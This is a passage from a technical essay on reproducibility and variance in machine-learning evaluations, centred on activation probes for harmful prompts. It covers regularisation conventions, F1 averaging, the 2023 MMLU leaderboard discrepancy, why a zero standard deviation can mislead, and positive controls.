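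Standardisation changes this scale separately for each coordinate. It subtracts the coordinate's training-set mean and divides by its standard deviation σⱼ. In terms of the original weights, the penalty becomes (λ/2) Σⱼ σⱼ²wⱼ², which penalises weights less on coordinates that vary little. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* standardises all its activations, and Khatri and colleagues don't mention doing so. lmprobe normalises by default when a probe combines several layers, but otherwise preprocesses only if the user asks.

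Defaults also change between versions. In scikit-learn, the default solver was liblinear until version 0.22 and has been lbfgs since. Unlike lbfgs, liblinear penalises the intercept along with the weights, so an old script that relies on the default now fits a slightly different model. Version 1.10 introduces a setting that picks the solver automatically, and according to the documentation, the choice "may change without a deprecation warning".

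The solver also stops after at most 100 iterations by default, even if it hasn't reached the minimum. An example in the lmprobe documentation raises this limit to 5,000. If lbfgs reaches the limit before the minimum, it stops in the same place each time it fits the same data, so an unfinished fit can look as stable across reruns as a finished one.

AdamW, the optimiser that Khatri and colleagues used, follows a third convention. Each step updates the weights by

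w ← w − η(u + κw)

where η is the learning rate, κ is the weight decay and u is a version of the gradient in which the optimiser has divided each coordinate by a running measure of its size. A penalty added to the loss would go through that division, but the term κw doesn't. No fixed formula therefore converts κ into λ.

The total effect of weight decay depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. On WildJailbreak, 50 passes over about 80,000 training prompts in batches of 1,024 take about 3,900 steps. If the learning rate stays at the paper's 0.00025, a weight decay of 0.01 would by itself shrink a weight by only 1% over those steps, whereas a decay of 1 would shrink it by 62%. The paper doesn't state its weight decay, but this omission probably matters little unless the value was unusually large.

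### From probabilities to a reported score

Two programs that compute identical probabilities can still report different scores. One may use a threshold of 0.5 and the other a threshold tuned on validation data. For a detection rate at 1% false alarms, one may set the threshold on validation prompts and the other on the test prompts. Setting it on the test prompts fixes the false alarm rate at about 1% on that test set, but not on new prompts.

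F1 can refer to any of several averages. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, and a probe flags 80 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones. The F1 score is 72.7% if harmful is the positive class and 96.6% if harmless is.

| Reported as F1 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary F1 for the harmful class | 160/220 | 72.7% |
| Macro F1, the plain average of the two classes | (72.7 + 96.6)/2 | 84.7% |
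| Weighted F1, which weights each class by its frequency | 0.1 × 72.7 + 0.9 × 96.6 | 94.2% |

The predictions are the same in all three rows. A paper that compares its own macro F1 with another paper's binary F1 could report a 12-point lead over an identical classifier.

### What a reader can recover from one paper

*Safety Beyond the Interface* reports single F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three data sets. Each score is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall listed beside it. Macro F1 usually doesn't equal that mean, so the scores are probably binary F1 for the harmful class.

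Khatri and colleagues give the layer, token, network, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, but not the dropout rate, weight decay, threshold, padding side, use of a chat template or seed. They took the network's design from *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), which also trained an MLP probe on final-layer activations. Someone reimplementing the probe could look there for the missing settings but would have to assume that Khatri and colleagues kept them.

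Beavertails has a more serious ambiguity. It consists of questions with answers. Khatri and colleagues note that it evaluates whether the response is harmful, but their method section describes passing each prompt through the model. One programmer might extract activations from the question alone, and another from the question and answer. Only the second would give the probe the text that the label describes. The data set also has a regular test split and a curated evaluation set, and the paper doesn't specify which one produced the 82.7%. Six open choices with two options each would already allow 64 programs, all consistent with the paper.

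The guard models' scores in the comparison come from two other papers, so the small gaps between the probe and WildGuard could be due to differences in code as well as in the classifiers.

In August 2026, Khatri and Chan followed up with *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?*, a reproducibility study of such probes across model families. The original had tested only one model. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, the follow-up reproduces the probes. Its finding on batch size, mentioned earlier, is about rounding during extraction and doesn't show whether another programmer would get 83% on Beavertails. Khatri is the first author of the original paper and could fill gaps in its description from memory or from the original code. A reproduction by the same researcher can test whether a result extends to other models but is a weak test of whether the written description is sufficient.

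### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

The best-known case of this problem involved a benchmark rather than a probe. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and in 2023 Hugging Face used it to rank models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. In a forum thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, users asked why the leaderboard's score for LLaMA 65B was so far below the one in the LLaMA paper. One of them ran the test with HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, and got a result close to the paper's.

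Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* ran the leaderboard's own software, HELM and the original MMLU code on the same set of models. The three programs used the same questions but differed in how they presented them and in what they counted as the model's answer. One program can have the model write a letter from A to D, while another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Neither method is obviously wrong. Users also reported a tokenisation problem in the leaderboard's software that lowered the scores of LLaMA models in particular, so it could also change the ranking. Repeating the leaderboard's evaluation would have given the same low scores.

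A later evaluation, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), made such comparisons easier. It used the same five worked examples per subject for all models and the same prompts for all except Claude. It also published every raw prompt and prediction and compared its scores with those the models' creators had reported.

We have no comparable study in which independent teams implement the same activation probe. The closest evidence from a text classifier is the essay grader in Belz's collection, where one team's score rose by about five points after the team rewrote the code in R. That case and the MMLU case show that shifts of several points can occur, but not how common they are among probes.

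### Finding the shift

In an independent reimplementation, a second programmer works only from the written description and doesn't see the original code until the new program has produced a score. Copied code would carry over any shift in the score that the original code causes. If the two scores differ by more than their run-to-run variation, either an unstated setting affects the score or one program has a bug, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

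Exchanging stored activations narrows the search. Each team trains its probe on its own activations and on the other team's, with the same split. Suppose this gives the following accuracies:

| | Team A's training code | Team B's training code |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's activations | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Team B's activations | 84.2% | 84.0% |

Changing the activations lowers the score by 5.9 points and changing the training code lowers it by 0.2, so the teams should look for the cause in the extraction. If Team B's code did worse only on Team B's activations, extraction and training would be interacting. This can happen when one team's activations are larger and only the other team's code standardises its inputs.

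The teams can also compare their activation vectors directly. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, rounding in bfloat16 changed prompt activations by only about 1%, so a typical difference of 30% would suggest that the teams used different tokens, layers or templates. If they also exchanged predicted probabilities, they could isolate differences in thresholds and metrics.

lmprobe lets researchers publish stored activations and train a probe on them without loading the language model. It also offers storage in float16 to save space, which could fail for a model such as Gemma-3-4B, whose activations exceed that format's range. The exchange works only if both teams have their examples in the same order. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), a study of safety classifiers on text embeddings, records a hash of the ordered rows for each result, which would let another team check this.

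That study's scripts also fail if a reproduced AUROC differs from a stored value. This check catches later changes to the code, but if the first version had read the wrong token, the stored value would contain the error too. Testing on data with a known answer avoids this problem.

The one-feature example above can serve as such a test. With 500 examples at +1, 500 at −1 and C = 1, the fitted weight should be 5.245, and a weight of 0.401 would mean someone had copied C into λ. To test the extraction code, a programmer can train a probe on the input embeddings to predict whether each raw prompt ends in a question mark. The last token determines the answer, so accuracy should be close to 100%. If the code reads a padding token or a fixed template marker instead, the probe gets the same vector for every prompt and can do no better than always guessing the more common class.

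Artificial activations can test the rest of the program. If both classes are normally distributed with unit variance in every direction and their means are a distance d apart, the best possible accuracy on balanced classes is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best AUROC is Φ(d/√2), a formula that Gulati and Wunder also use. For d = 2, these are 84.1% and 92.1%. The accuracy has a standard error of 0.37 percentage points on 10,000 test examples, so a score of 87% would suggest leakage from the test set or an error in the metric. A score of 80% with plenty of training data would suggest a fault in the training.

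## What does a standard deviation of zero show?

A constant shift from the implementation doesn't affect the standard deviation, because it is the same in every run. Neither does any other frozen source of variation, meaning one that a team holds at a single value in all its runs. A hundred runs can therefore have identical scores, and a standard deviation of zero, even when the score depends heavily on something the team never varied.

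### Which part of the variance the runs estimate

Let A be a source that the runs vary, such as the training seed, and B one that they hold fixed, such as the split. The law of total variance, applied earlier to stored activations and to training examples, divides the variance of the score s into two terms:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | B)] + Var(E[s | B])

The first term is the average variance between runs that share B, and the second is the variance between values of B. To see why they add up, write μ for the overall mean and split the deviation of a score into two parts:

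s − μ = (s − E[s | B]) + (E[s | B] − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the two terms plus twice the average product of the brackets. This average is zero because, at any fixed B, the right-hand bracket is constant and the left-hand bracket averages zero.

If all the runs use the same value b, their variance estimates only Var(s | B = b). Suppose there are two equally likely splits, and every seed gives a score of 90% on the first and 84% on the second. The variance is zero within each split and 3² = 9 between them, so the standard deviation across both splits is three points. A team that runs twenty seeds on the first split gets 90% every time and a standard deviation of zero. It would get the same twenty scores whether the second split gave 60%, 84% or 90%.

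More runs don't help. The mean of k runs that share B has variance

Var(E[s | B]) + E[Var(s | B)]/k

and only the part divided by k shrinks. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the same limit in terms of correlation: holding a source fixed makes repeated scores correlated, and if the correlation is strong enough, extra runs no longer reduce the variance of their average. Two runs that share B have a correlation of Var(E[s | B])/Var(s). In the example with two splits this is exactly 1, so identical scores are also what a team would see if the frozen source caused all the variance.

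*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) estimates both terms for another kind of evaluation. AI agents judged whether the returns in simulated financial samples were predictable, and each agent analysed each sample three times. Differences between runs on the same sample accounted for 26% of the variance of a single decision for Opus, 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra. With all three models, a researcher who reran the agent on only one sample would probably have missed more than half of the variance, although the decomposition is exploratory and rests on 40 samples.

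The choice of test examples remains the exception, because a bootstrap or a variance formula can estimate its effect from one run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also points this out for language-model benchmarks. A run on n test examples contains n draws of that source, but only one training seed and one extraction.

### Repeats on one frozen draw

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading results can be when one source of variance is held fixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs to solve 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from a few worked examples. In one condition, the model wrote two programs per puzzle, and an evolutionary search then altered and recombined them at random without calling the model again.

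When the researchers repeated the search four times from the same initial programs, the number of puzzles solved had a standard deviation of 0.19. When they had the model write new initial programs three times, the standard deviation was 2.24. For programs in ordinary Python instead of a restricted language, it was 2.02. They conclude that the error bar from reusing the same initial programs was an order of magnitude too small. The variance with the same initial programs (0.19²) was less than 1% of the variance with new ones (2.24²).

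Both standard deviations come from very few runs, but the gap between them is too large for the small samples to explain. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval is about 0.11 to 0.71 for the smaller standard deviation and about 1.2 to 14 for the larger.

The initial programs correspond to a probe's stored activations. A team that retrains its probe on one stored copy repeats only the last step, which takes little compute, from a fixed starting point. The ratio between the two spreads could be much smaller for probes, especially those applied only to the prompt, but the team couldn't tell from the retrained scores alone.

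In the same study, scores also varied widely in a case where the researchers had fixed every seed they controlled. With a budget of eight model calls per puzzle, the search could ask the model for further changes along the way. Eight runs with the same initial programs and search seed had a standard deviation of 1.86, and 23 of the 120 puzzles scored differently from run to run. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute this to the provider's model, whose responses varied between runs. The tiny spread at a budget of two calls did not predict the spread at eight because the procedure then contained another random step.

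### Three ways to get zero

A standard deviation of zero can be ambiguous even for the source that a team meant to vary. The source may have no effect on the score, the new seeds may never have reached a random step, or the metric may not be able to detect the change.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports standard deviations of zero in a case where the seed did change something. The model's forward pass is deterministic, but the seed picks the slice of validation data used to calibrate the classifier. Over three seeds, the micro-averaged score was 26.61 ± 0.00 on GoEmotions and 48.77 ± 0.00 on ECtHR, because all three slices led to the same calibrated setting. On Reuters, the same procedure gave 62.76 ± 1.86. The paper describes the first two results as "perfectly seed-stable", but this kind of calibration can return the same setting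 for many slices and a different one for others, so three seeds can't show how small a change in the slice would alter the setting.

The standard deviation is also zero if the seed never reaches a random step. For example, some solvers don't use random_state, and a program that assigns texts to splits by their hash doesn't use the split seed. If a program loads stored activations, changing the text-generation seed has no effect either, because the text already exists.

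Careful programming can also produce a standard deviation of zero. In the notebooks of Bajwa and Poesio, every random step seeds its own local generator at the point of use, so running the cells in another order doesn't change the splits. If someone tested the robustness of such a program by changing only the global seed, every score would stay the same, because no step draws from the global generator. They might then report that the probe is insensitive to the seed.

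Logging a quantity that should vary with the seed helps show whether changing the seed had any effect. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a small sparse autoencoder with five seeds. Training stopped at epochs ranging from 17 to 35, so the seeds did change the runs, although the final losses alone, all between 0.693 and 0.695, might suggest otherwise. For a probe, comparing the initial weights of two runs would serve the same purpose.

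A classifier described as deterministic may still depend on a seed that nobody changed. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) compares five classifiers that detect leukaemia in images of blood cells. The three neural networks ran with three seeds each. The two classifiers trained on frozen image features ran once, on the grounds that they train deterministically with a fixed random state. One of them, LightGBM, builds 400 decision trees and gives each tree a random 80% of the 1,280 features. Fixing the random state at 42 makes a rerun identical, but another value would give the trees different features. LightGBM's AUROC of 0.744 has no "±" because nobody measured its spread across seeds, so that spread is unknown, not necessarily zero.

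A metric can stay the same across seeds even when the probe changes. A probe that gets every test example right with every seed is at the metric's ceiling, but its weights may still differ a good deal between runs, and a harder test set might show the difference. Rounding hides smaller changes, since accuracies of 89.8%, 90.2% and 90.4% all become 90% in a table of whole percentages.

Flips can also cancel out. Suppose retraining changes the verdict on 28 of 1,000 examples, 14 from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, although the flip rate is 2.8%.

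Exact cancellation isn't very likely, however. If each of the 28 flips is equally likely to go either way, the probability that they balance is 15%. The probability that five re-runs with 28 flips each all leave accuracy unchanged is less than 1 in 10,000. Cancellation can therefore plausibly explain one unchanged accuracy but not a long series of them, which a ceiling or a seed that does nothing would easily explain.

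An exact zero on a large test set is therefore somewhat suspicious when training starts from random weights. Even on QQP, the most stable of the fine-tuning results quoted earlier, accuracy varied slightly between seeds. If a neural network gets exactly the same score on thousands of examples with five supposedly different seeds, it is more likely that the seed wasn't passed to the training code than that training is extraordinarily stable.

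### Agents that kept choosing seed 42

Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, traced a standard deviation of zero to a seed that the runs shared by habit. Eniolade gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and a written specification for a security audit. Each agent had to write its own code for three attacks and a calibration test, then combine the results into a score from 0 to 100. Three models each did six versions of the task three times, for a total of 54 runs.

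On each of the six versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted the same score in all three runs, so the standard deviation was 0.00. The runs weren't identical, since on one version the agent took nine turns, then five, then nine. One part of the audit tests whether an attacker could tell which patients were in the training data. This test requires training four models on random subsets, but Claude's code set the random seed to 42 every time. Eniolade's reference solution also used 42, although the agents couldn't see it and were free to choose any seed.

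Eniolade concludes that the agreement reflects "seed alignment, not fundamental model determinism", and expects another seed to produce a small spread. GPT-4.1's results support this. It also usually used seed 42 but occasionally used a different one, and its scores on one version had a standard deviation of 0.35 points.

The grading of the audits produces a second standard deviation of zero, for a different reason. An agent got full marks if its total was within 5 points of the reference and each of the four components, scored from 0 to 1, was within 0.10. GPT-4.1 got full marks in all 18 runs, so its marks had no spread even where its submitted scores did. The attack on training-data privacy counts for 25 of the 100 points, so if it caused the whole 0.35-point spread in submitted scores, that component varied by only about 0.014. The tolerance is meant to allow for legitimate differences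 between implementations, but it would also hide variation several times as large as this.

Human programmers have the same habit. Several of the probe studies discussed here use seed 42, and so do many tutorials. If two teams split the same data set with the same library function and both type 42, they get the same split, so their agreement isn't evidence that the choice of split is unimportant. Researchers who want independent runs have to assign different seeds and record them, because runs left to choose their own seeds may all use 42.

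### How much n unchanged runs rule out

Suppose a team has checked that its seeds work and that its metric is fine enough to register a change. An absence of change then puts a limit on how often the source has an effect. Let p be the probability that a re-run gives a different score from the original. If the re-runs are independent, all n of them agree with the original with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

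p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Unchanged re-runs (n) | Exact 95% upper bound on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | more than 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Five re-runs that all give the original score are thus compatible with a source of variance that changes the score almost half the time. The GoEmotions result has three seeds, or two re-runs after the original, so the chance that a fourth seed would give a different score could be as high as 78%.

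The bound limits how often the score changes but not how much it changes. This matters when training runs occasionally fail outright, as seems to have happened in some of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. If one seed in five fails, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five re-runs will include no failures. For a frozen source, n is zero and the bound stays at 100%, no matter how many runs the team has made.

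The formula assumes independent trials, but the comparisons behind the 201,960 unchanged float32 verdicts in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* overlap. Counting every verdict as a trial therefore overstates n. It gives an upper bound of 0.0015%, or one flip in about 67,000 verdicts.

Each of the 1,870 test texts is counted 108 times. A text that lies far from the threshold for one probe probably does for another probe trained on the same labels, so the repeated comparisons add little information. In the extreme case where a text flips in either all of its comparisons or none, the probability of seeing no flips is (1 − p)¹⁸⁷⁰, and the bound on p is 0.16%.

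The study compared batches of 4 with 8, 8 with 16, and 4 with 16 for each of the six combinations of model and data set. When a verdict is the same at 4 and 8, and also at 8 and 16, it has to be the same at 4 and 16, so only two of the three comparisons are informative.

| What counts as a trial | n | Upper bound | What the bound describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict | 201,960 | 0.0015% | Nothing, because the verdicts aren't independent |
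| A test text | 1,870 | 0.16% | The share of new texts with any flip, under the batch sizes and probes tested |
| An informative pair of runs | 12 | 22% | The chance that a new pair of runs has any flips |

Even the 12 pairs aren't fully independent, since they involve only three models. For predicting whether float32 verdicts will stay the same at a new batch size on a new model, the number of trials is closer to 12 than to 200,000. The calculation is conservative for Llama and Qwen at the prompt, where bit-identical activations make a flip almost impossible on the hardware tested.

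The effect of shared material can be large. Albzour's test set has 1,867 images from only 28 patients. Resampling patients gave a 95% interval of 0.767 to 0.934 for the best network's AUROC, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.043. The Hanley and McNeil formula, which treats the images as independent, gives about 0.008. Albzour notes that with so few patients, the intervals of all five classifiers overlap. Likewise, if a rerun changed none of the 1,867 predictions, it would count as far fewer than 1,867 independent trials for a claim about new patients.

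### What an exact rerun establishes

Researchers can also aim for zero deliberately, by keeping every setting the same and checking that the score comes back. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* includes such a control. The study trained all 864 of its probes again from scratch on the stored activations and scored each one on nine sets of test activations. All 7,776 resulting rows had the same accuracy and the same macro F1 as before. (In 1,440 of the rows, the activations include Gemma's float16 values, most of which were unusable, so agreement there means little.)

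This establishes repeatability, which is informative because training involved many random draws. Two thirds of the probes are networks with hidden layers, dropout and small batches. Any randomness that the fixed seed didn't control, such as an unpredictable order of addition on the graphics processor, could have changed the score of any of hundreds of probes. If each of the 768 usable probes counts as one trial, the chance that a repeated training gives different scores under those settings is below about 0.4%.

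The check can fail in practice. Balusamy and Mohan (2026) began the work in *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* after getting different numbers from supposedly identical evaluations of guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The cause was a kernel in vLLM that serves models fine-tuned with LoRA. Unlike the usual forward-pass kernels, it adds partial sums in whatever order the cores finish. No seed controls that order, so a single run with every seed recorded would have looked fully specified when it was not.

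Language models used as judges show the same contrast. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each grade 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times, at temperature zero and with a different seed each time. The average standard deviation per item was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro. At temperature zero there is no sampling for a seed to influence, so the spread in the other two models' grades must come from something the settings didn't record. Claude's 30 repeat grades all matched the first ones, which puts the upper bound on its chance of changing a grade at about 10%, if the repeats are treated as independent.

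Repeatability also helps identify the cause of a later difference. If a rerun with identical settings changes nothing, and a rerun with a different batch size changes accuracy by 0.47 points, the batch size caused the change. Without the identical rerun, a reader could suspect that the probe's training had drifted. Before testing new initial programs, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues repeated the original experiment and got the same 59.33 solved puzzles, with all 360 individual results unchanged. They take this as proof that their code hadn't changed in the meantime, so the later spread of 2.24 had to come from the new programs.

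For the two 8-billion-parameter models, an exact rerun of the probe training can't separate the effect of float32 from that of the processor, because both changed at once.

An exact rerun also doesn't supply the seed baseline that the study lacks. Both rounds of training used seed 42, so according to the paper, the control doesn't show how much a probe would move under another seed. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, two seeds would typically differ by about as much as the largest effect of batch size or number format at the prompt.

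A standard deviation of zero also applies only to the machine that produced it. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, fixed weights and fixed video frames made each forward pass deterministic. On another type of graphics processor, however, the values for individual items differed by up to 0.113, although averages over a whole condition agreed to within 0.0059. A nominally deterministic solver also gave slightly different results on different computers. The researchers therefore ran every analysis that claims an effect is absent on one computer. This keeps hardware differences from being mistaken for an effect, but it also leaves variance from hardware unmeasured, so the absence is shown only for that computer.

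### Positive controls

A laboratory that reports no trace of a substance usually also tests a sample known to contain it, to show that the test works. This is called a positive control. The equivalent for a probe is to make a change that should alter the result and check that the evaluation detects it.

Balusamy and Mohan's experiment includes a check that its test can detect differences. They wrote a replacement kernel that adds the partial sums in a fixed order, then ran the old and new kernels five times each on identical inputs and compared the later outputs with the first. The new kernel's outputs never differed. The old kernel's outputs differed in 97.61% of comparisons under the same test, so the new kernel's zero was not caused by too coarse a comparison or by a bug that compared each output with itself.

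Balusamy and Mohan's other measurements show how quickly sensitivity falls as the metric gets coarser. With the old kernel, only 17.30% of repeated answers to maths problems differed in their text, and only some of those differences changed whether the answer was correct. If they had compared only the number of correct answers, they would have needed far more repeats to notice a problem.

The float32 result in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* has a similar control. In bfloat16, with the same code, probes and texts, changing the batch size flipped 0.143% of prompt verdicts. At that rate, the 50,490 float32 comparisons at the prompt would have contained about 72 flips, but there were none. A single test set of 1,000 examples would have been much less informative, because at the same rate it would show no flips about 24% of the time.

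A good control should change the score by about as much as the effect in question. Shuffling all the training labels should bring a probe down to chance, which shows that the score can change, but an evaluation that detects a fall of 40 points could still miss one of half a point. Reversing the labels of 10 out of 1,000 test examples tests for a smaller change. If the probe is 90% accurate, about nine predictions that were correct will now count as wrong and about one that was wrong will count as correct, so accuracy should fall by about 0.8 points. If the reported score doesn't change, the table may show too few decimal places or the program may be reading an old results file.

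The change also has to enter the program before the step under test. Reversing the test labels checks the metric but not the extraction, because the activations don't depend on the labels. To test whether the program really recomputed the activations, a researcher can switch from float32 to bfloat16 and compare the new activations with the old ones. Rounding should change them by up to about 1%. If every number is identical to the last bit, the program has probably loaded the stored copy, so the researcher is comparing a file with itself.

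## Which protocol detects which source, and when is one seed enough?

The table compares seven protocols for repeating an evaluation, each of which varies different inputs. The comparison assumes that a team changes only what the first column lists.

| Protocol | Detects | Mixes together | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-seed rerun | Randomness that no seed controls, such as an unpredictable order of addition | All such random steps in the part of the program that runs again | The effect of every setting, including the seed |
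| New training seeds | Random draws in the probe's training | Initial weights, order of examples and dropout | Split, test items, extraction, code, language model |
| Bootstrap over test items | Item sampling error | Nothing else, if the items are independent | Training examples, seed, extraction, code, texts from other sources |
| Repeated splits | The choice of examples | Training examples and test examples, plus the seed if it changes too | Extraction, code, language model, and part of what a new data set would change |
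| Re-extraction in another configuration | Rounding, and the changes it causes in generated text | Batch size, number format and processor, if more than one of them changes | Seed, split, code, language model |
| Retraining the language model | Differences between models trained by the same recipe | The model's seed, the new extraction and the refitted probe | Test items, code, other training recipes |
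| Independent reimplementation | Unstated settings and programming errors | All differences between the two programs | Errors in the data or the description that both teams share |

The first four protocols can use stored activations, so for a probe they take little compute. Re-extraction requires running the language model on all the texts again. Most teams can't retrain the model, and a reimplementation takes a second programmer's time.

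### One spread with two possible sources

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* has a small example of a spread that is hard to attribute to one source. One of its probes separates sentences whose moral value depends on a combination of words, such as a judge freeing an innocent or a guilty prisoner. The study trained this probe on 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and recorded the onset, the first checkpoint at which mean accuracy across layers reached 70%. With four seeds, the onset was at 4,000 training steps twice and 7,000 twice. At the last checkpoint, accuracy was 76.9% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

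The study calls these split seeds, and the split alone could explain the whole spread in accuracy. The test set has 40 sentence pairs, or 80 sentences, so a single layer's probe at 77% accuracy has a standard error of about 4.7 points. If the initial weights also differed between runs, they could have contributed to the spread, because these probes have no weight penalty and stop training after 50 passes through the data. Four runs with different initial weights on one fixed split would measure that contribution.

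A researcher who only wants the total spread doesn't need to separate the two sources, and the total is enough to question one of the study's conclusions. The study concludes that the onset for these sentences comes before the onset for grammatical errors, which came at 6,000 steps in a single-seed run. But for two of the four seeds, the onset for these sentences came after 6,000 steps, so the order is still uncertain.

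### How to spend twenty fits

Suppose a probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across splits, 0.5 across training seeds and 0.1 across extractions. If the three effects are independent and simply add up, the total variance is

1.5² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 2.51

and the total standard deviation is about 1.6 points. A team that varies only the training seed captures 0.25/2.51, or a tenth of the variance.

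Now suppose the team can afford 20 fits and leaves extraction aside. With K splits and J seeds on each split, the average score has a standard error of

SE = √(2.25/K + 0.25/(KJ))

| Splits (K) | Seeds per split (J) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.35 |

All four designs need the same number of fits. The team with one split would also overestimate its precision. It would observe a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, divide by √20 and report a standard error of 0.11, which is 13 times too small.

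The last row assumes 20 independent samples of data. In practice, the splits repeatedly divide one data set, so they overlap and the gain is smaller. For 80/20 splits, the Nadeau and Bengio correction described earlier gives √((1/20 + 0.25) × 2.5), or about 0.87 points, which is still well below 1.5.

### Estimating the components separately

Twenty splits with one seed each give the best average, but they can't show how much of the spread comes from the seed. For that, the team needs several seeds on each of several splits. The variance between seeds on the same split, averaged over the splits, estimates the seed component v_seed. The variance between the split averages contains the split component plus v_seed/J, so

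v_split = (variance of the split averages) − v_seed/J

For example, four splits with five seeds each might have average accuracies of 88, 89, 91 and 92%. The variance of these averages is 3.33. If the variance between seeds is 0.25, the split component is 3.33 − 0.25/5 = 3.28, a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The subtraction can give a negative number, which means the split effect is too small to measure with this design.

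Variance component analysis extends this calculation to more sources and to incomplete designs. In the 2023 paper discussed at the start, Hagmann and colleagues fit a mixed-effects model to scores for individual test items instead of one average per run. The model describes each score as an overall mean plus a random contribution from each source. It estimates one variance for the items, one for each setting that changed between runs, and one for whatever is left over.

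Hagmann and colleagues summarise the result as a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between test items. If the items contributed a variance of 60, the regularisation setting 25 and the remainder 15, the reliability would be 60% and the setting would account for a quarter of the variance. Reporting the regularisation strength would then matter more than running extra seeds. The result doesn't include variance from a frozen source.

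Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Tale of Two Variances* that the components also depend on the amount of training data. They studied networks that predict a number and its uncertainty, using six regression data sets. For each of nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples, they drew 50 training sets and scored every resulting network on one fixed test set. The score was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the predicted distribution with the true value.

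For several methods, the variance between runs fell steadily as the training set grew. But for networks trained to output their own variance, the variance between runs peaked at intermediate training set sizes on some data sets. On Kin8nm, a data set about the movement of a robot arm, the peak was at 500 examples. At that size, single runs of one method differed from the average of the 50 runs by 40.4% (root mean square), and only 14.0% of them came within 10% of the average. On Seoul Bike, the figures at the peak were 93.6% and 5.9%. Changing the training objective removed much of the irregularity.

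Zhan and colleagues use the law of total variance to separate noise for a fixed network from variance between trained networks. Each repetition draws a new training set and new initial weights together, so the variance between networks mixes those two sources. They also report rank correlations above 0.96 between the variance and the error of a single run. Such a high correlation is nearly automatic, since a standard deviation measures the typical distance of one run from the average. More usefully, they find that a spread measured at one training size may not hold at another. Their networks are not probes, but a team that measures seed variance for a probe trained on 2,000 prompts shouldn't assume the same value for one trained on 200.

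### What Bouthillier and colleagues measured

The largest comparison of sources in this literature is *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Bouthillier and colleagues. It covers five tasks:

- classifying small photographs (CIFAR10) with a convolutional network
- marking the objects in photographs (PascalVOC), also with a convolutional network
- judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) with BERT
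- judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) with BERT
- predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule, with a small multilayer perceptron

The researchers ran 200 seeds for each source of variance while holding the other sources fixed. The sources were the data sample, the initial weights, the order of the examples, dropout and random changes to the training inputs. To vary the data sample, they drew training examples with replacement and tested on the examples left out. They also measured the effect of hyperparameter search, the automated choice of settings such as the learning rate, by repeating each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

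The choice of data sample caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, so their standard deviation could still be up to 70% as large. The order of the examples mattered about as much as the initial weights, as did hyperparameter search when averaged over the three methods. On the three classification tasks, the spread between data samples was close to the item sampling error calculated from the size of the test set, so much of the variance between data samples came from the limited number of test examples.

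The sources of variance interact in these experiments, so their components can't simply be added up. The total was of the same order of magnitude as published improvements on the same tasks.

The second half of the study asks how to estimate a method's average score with a limited budget. The ideal estimator changes everything in every run, including a new hyperparameter search. A cheaper estimator does the search once and reuses the settings. Its runs are correlated, because they all share the outcome of one search. If the correlation between two runs is ρ, then k runs are worth

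k_eff = 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

independent runs, and k_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. In the example with 20 seeds on one split, ρ is 0.9 (2.25/2.5), so the 20 runs are worth about 1.1 independent runs.

The researchers tested three versions of the cheap estimator with up to 100 runs:

| What changes between runs | Number of ideal runs that 100 cheap runs are worth |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | At most 2 |
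| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

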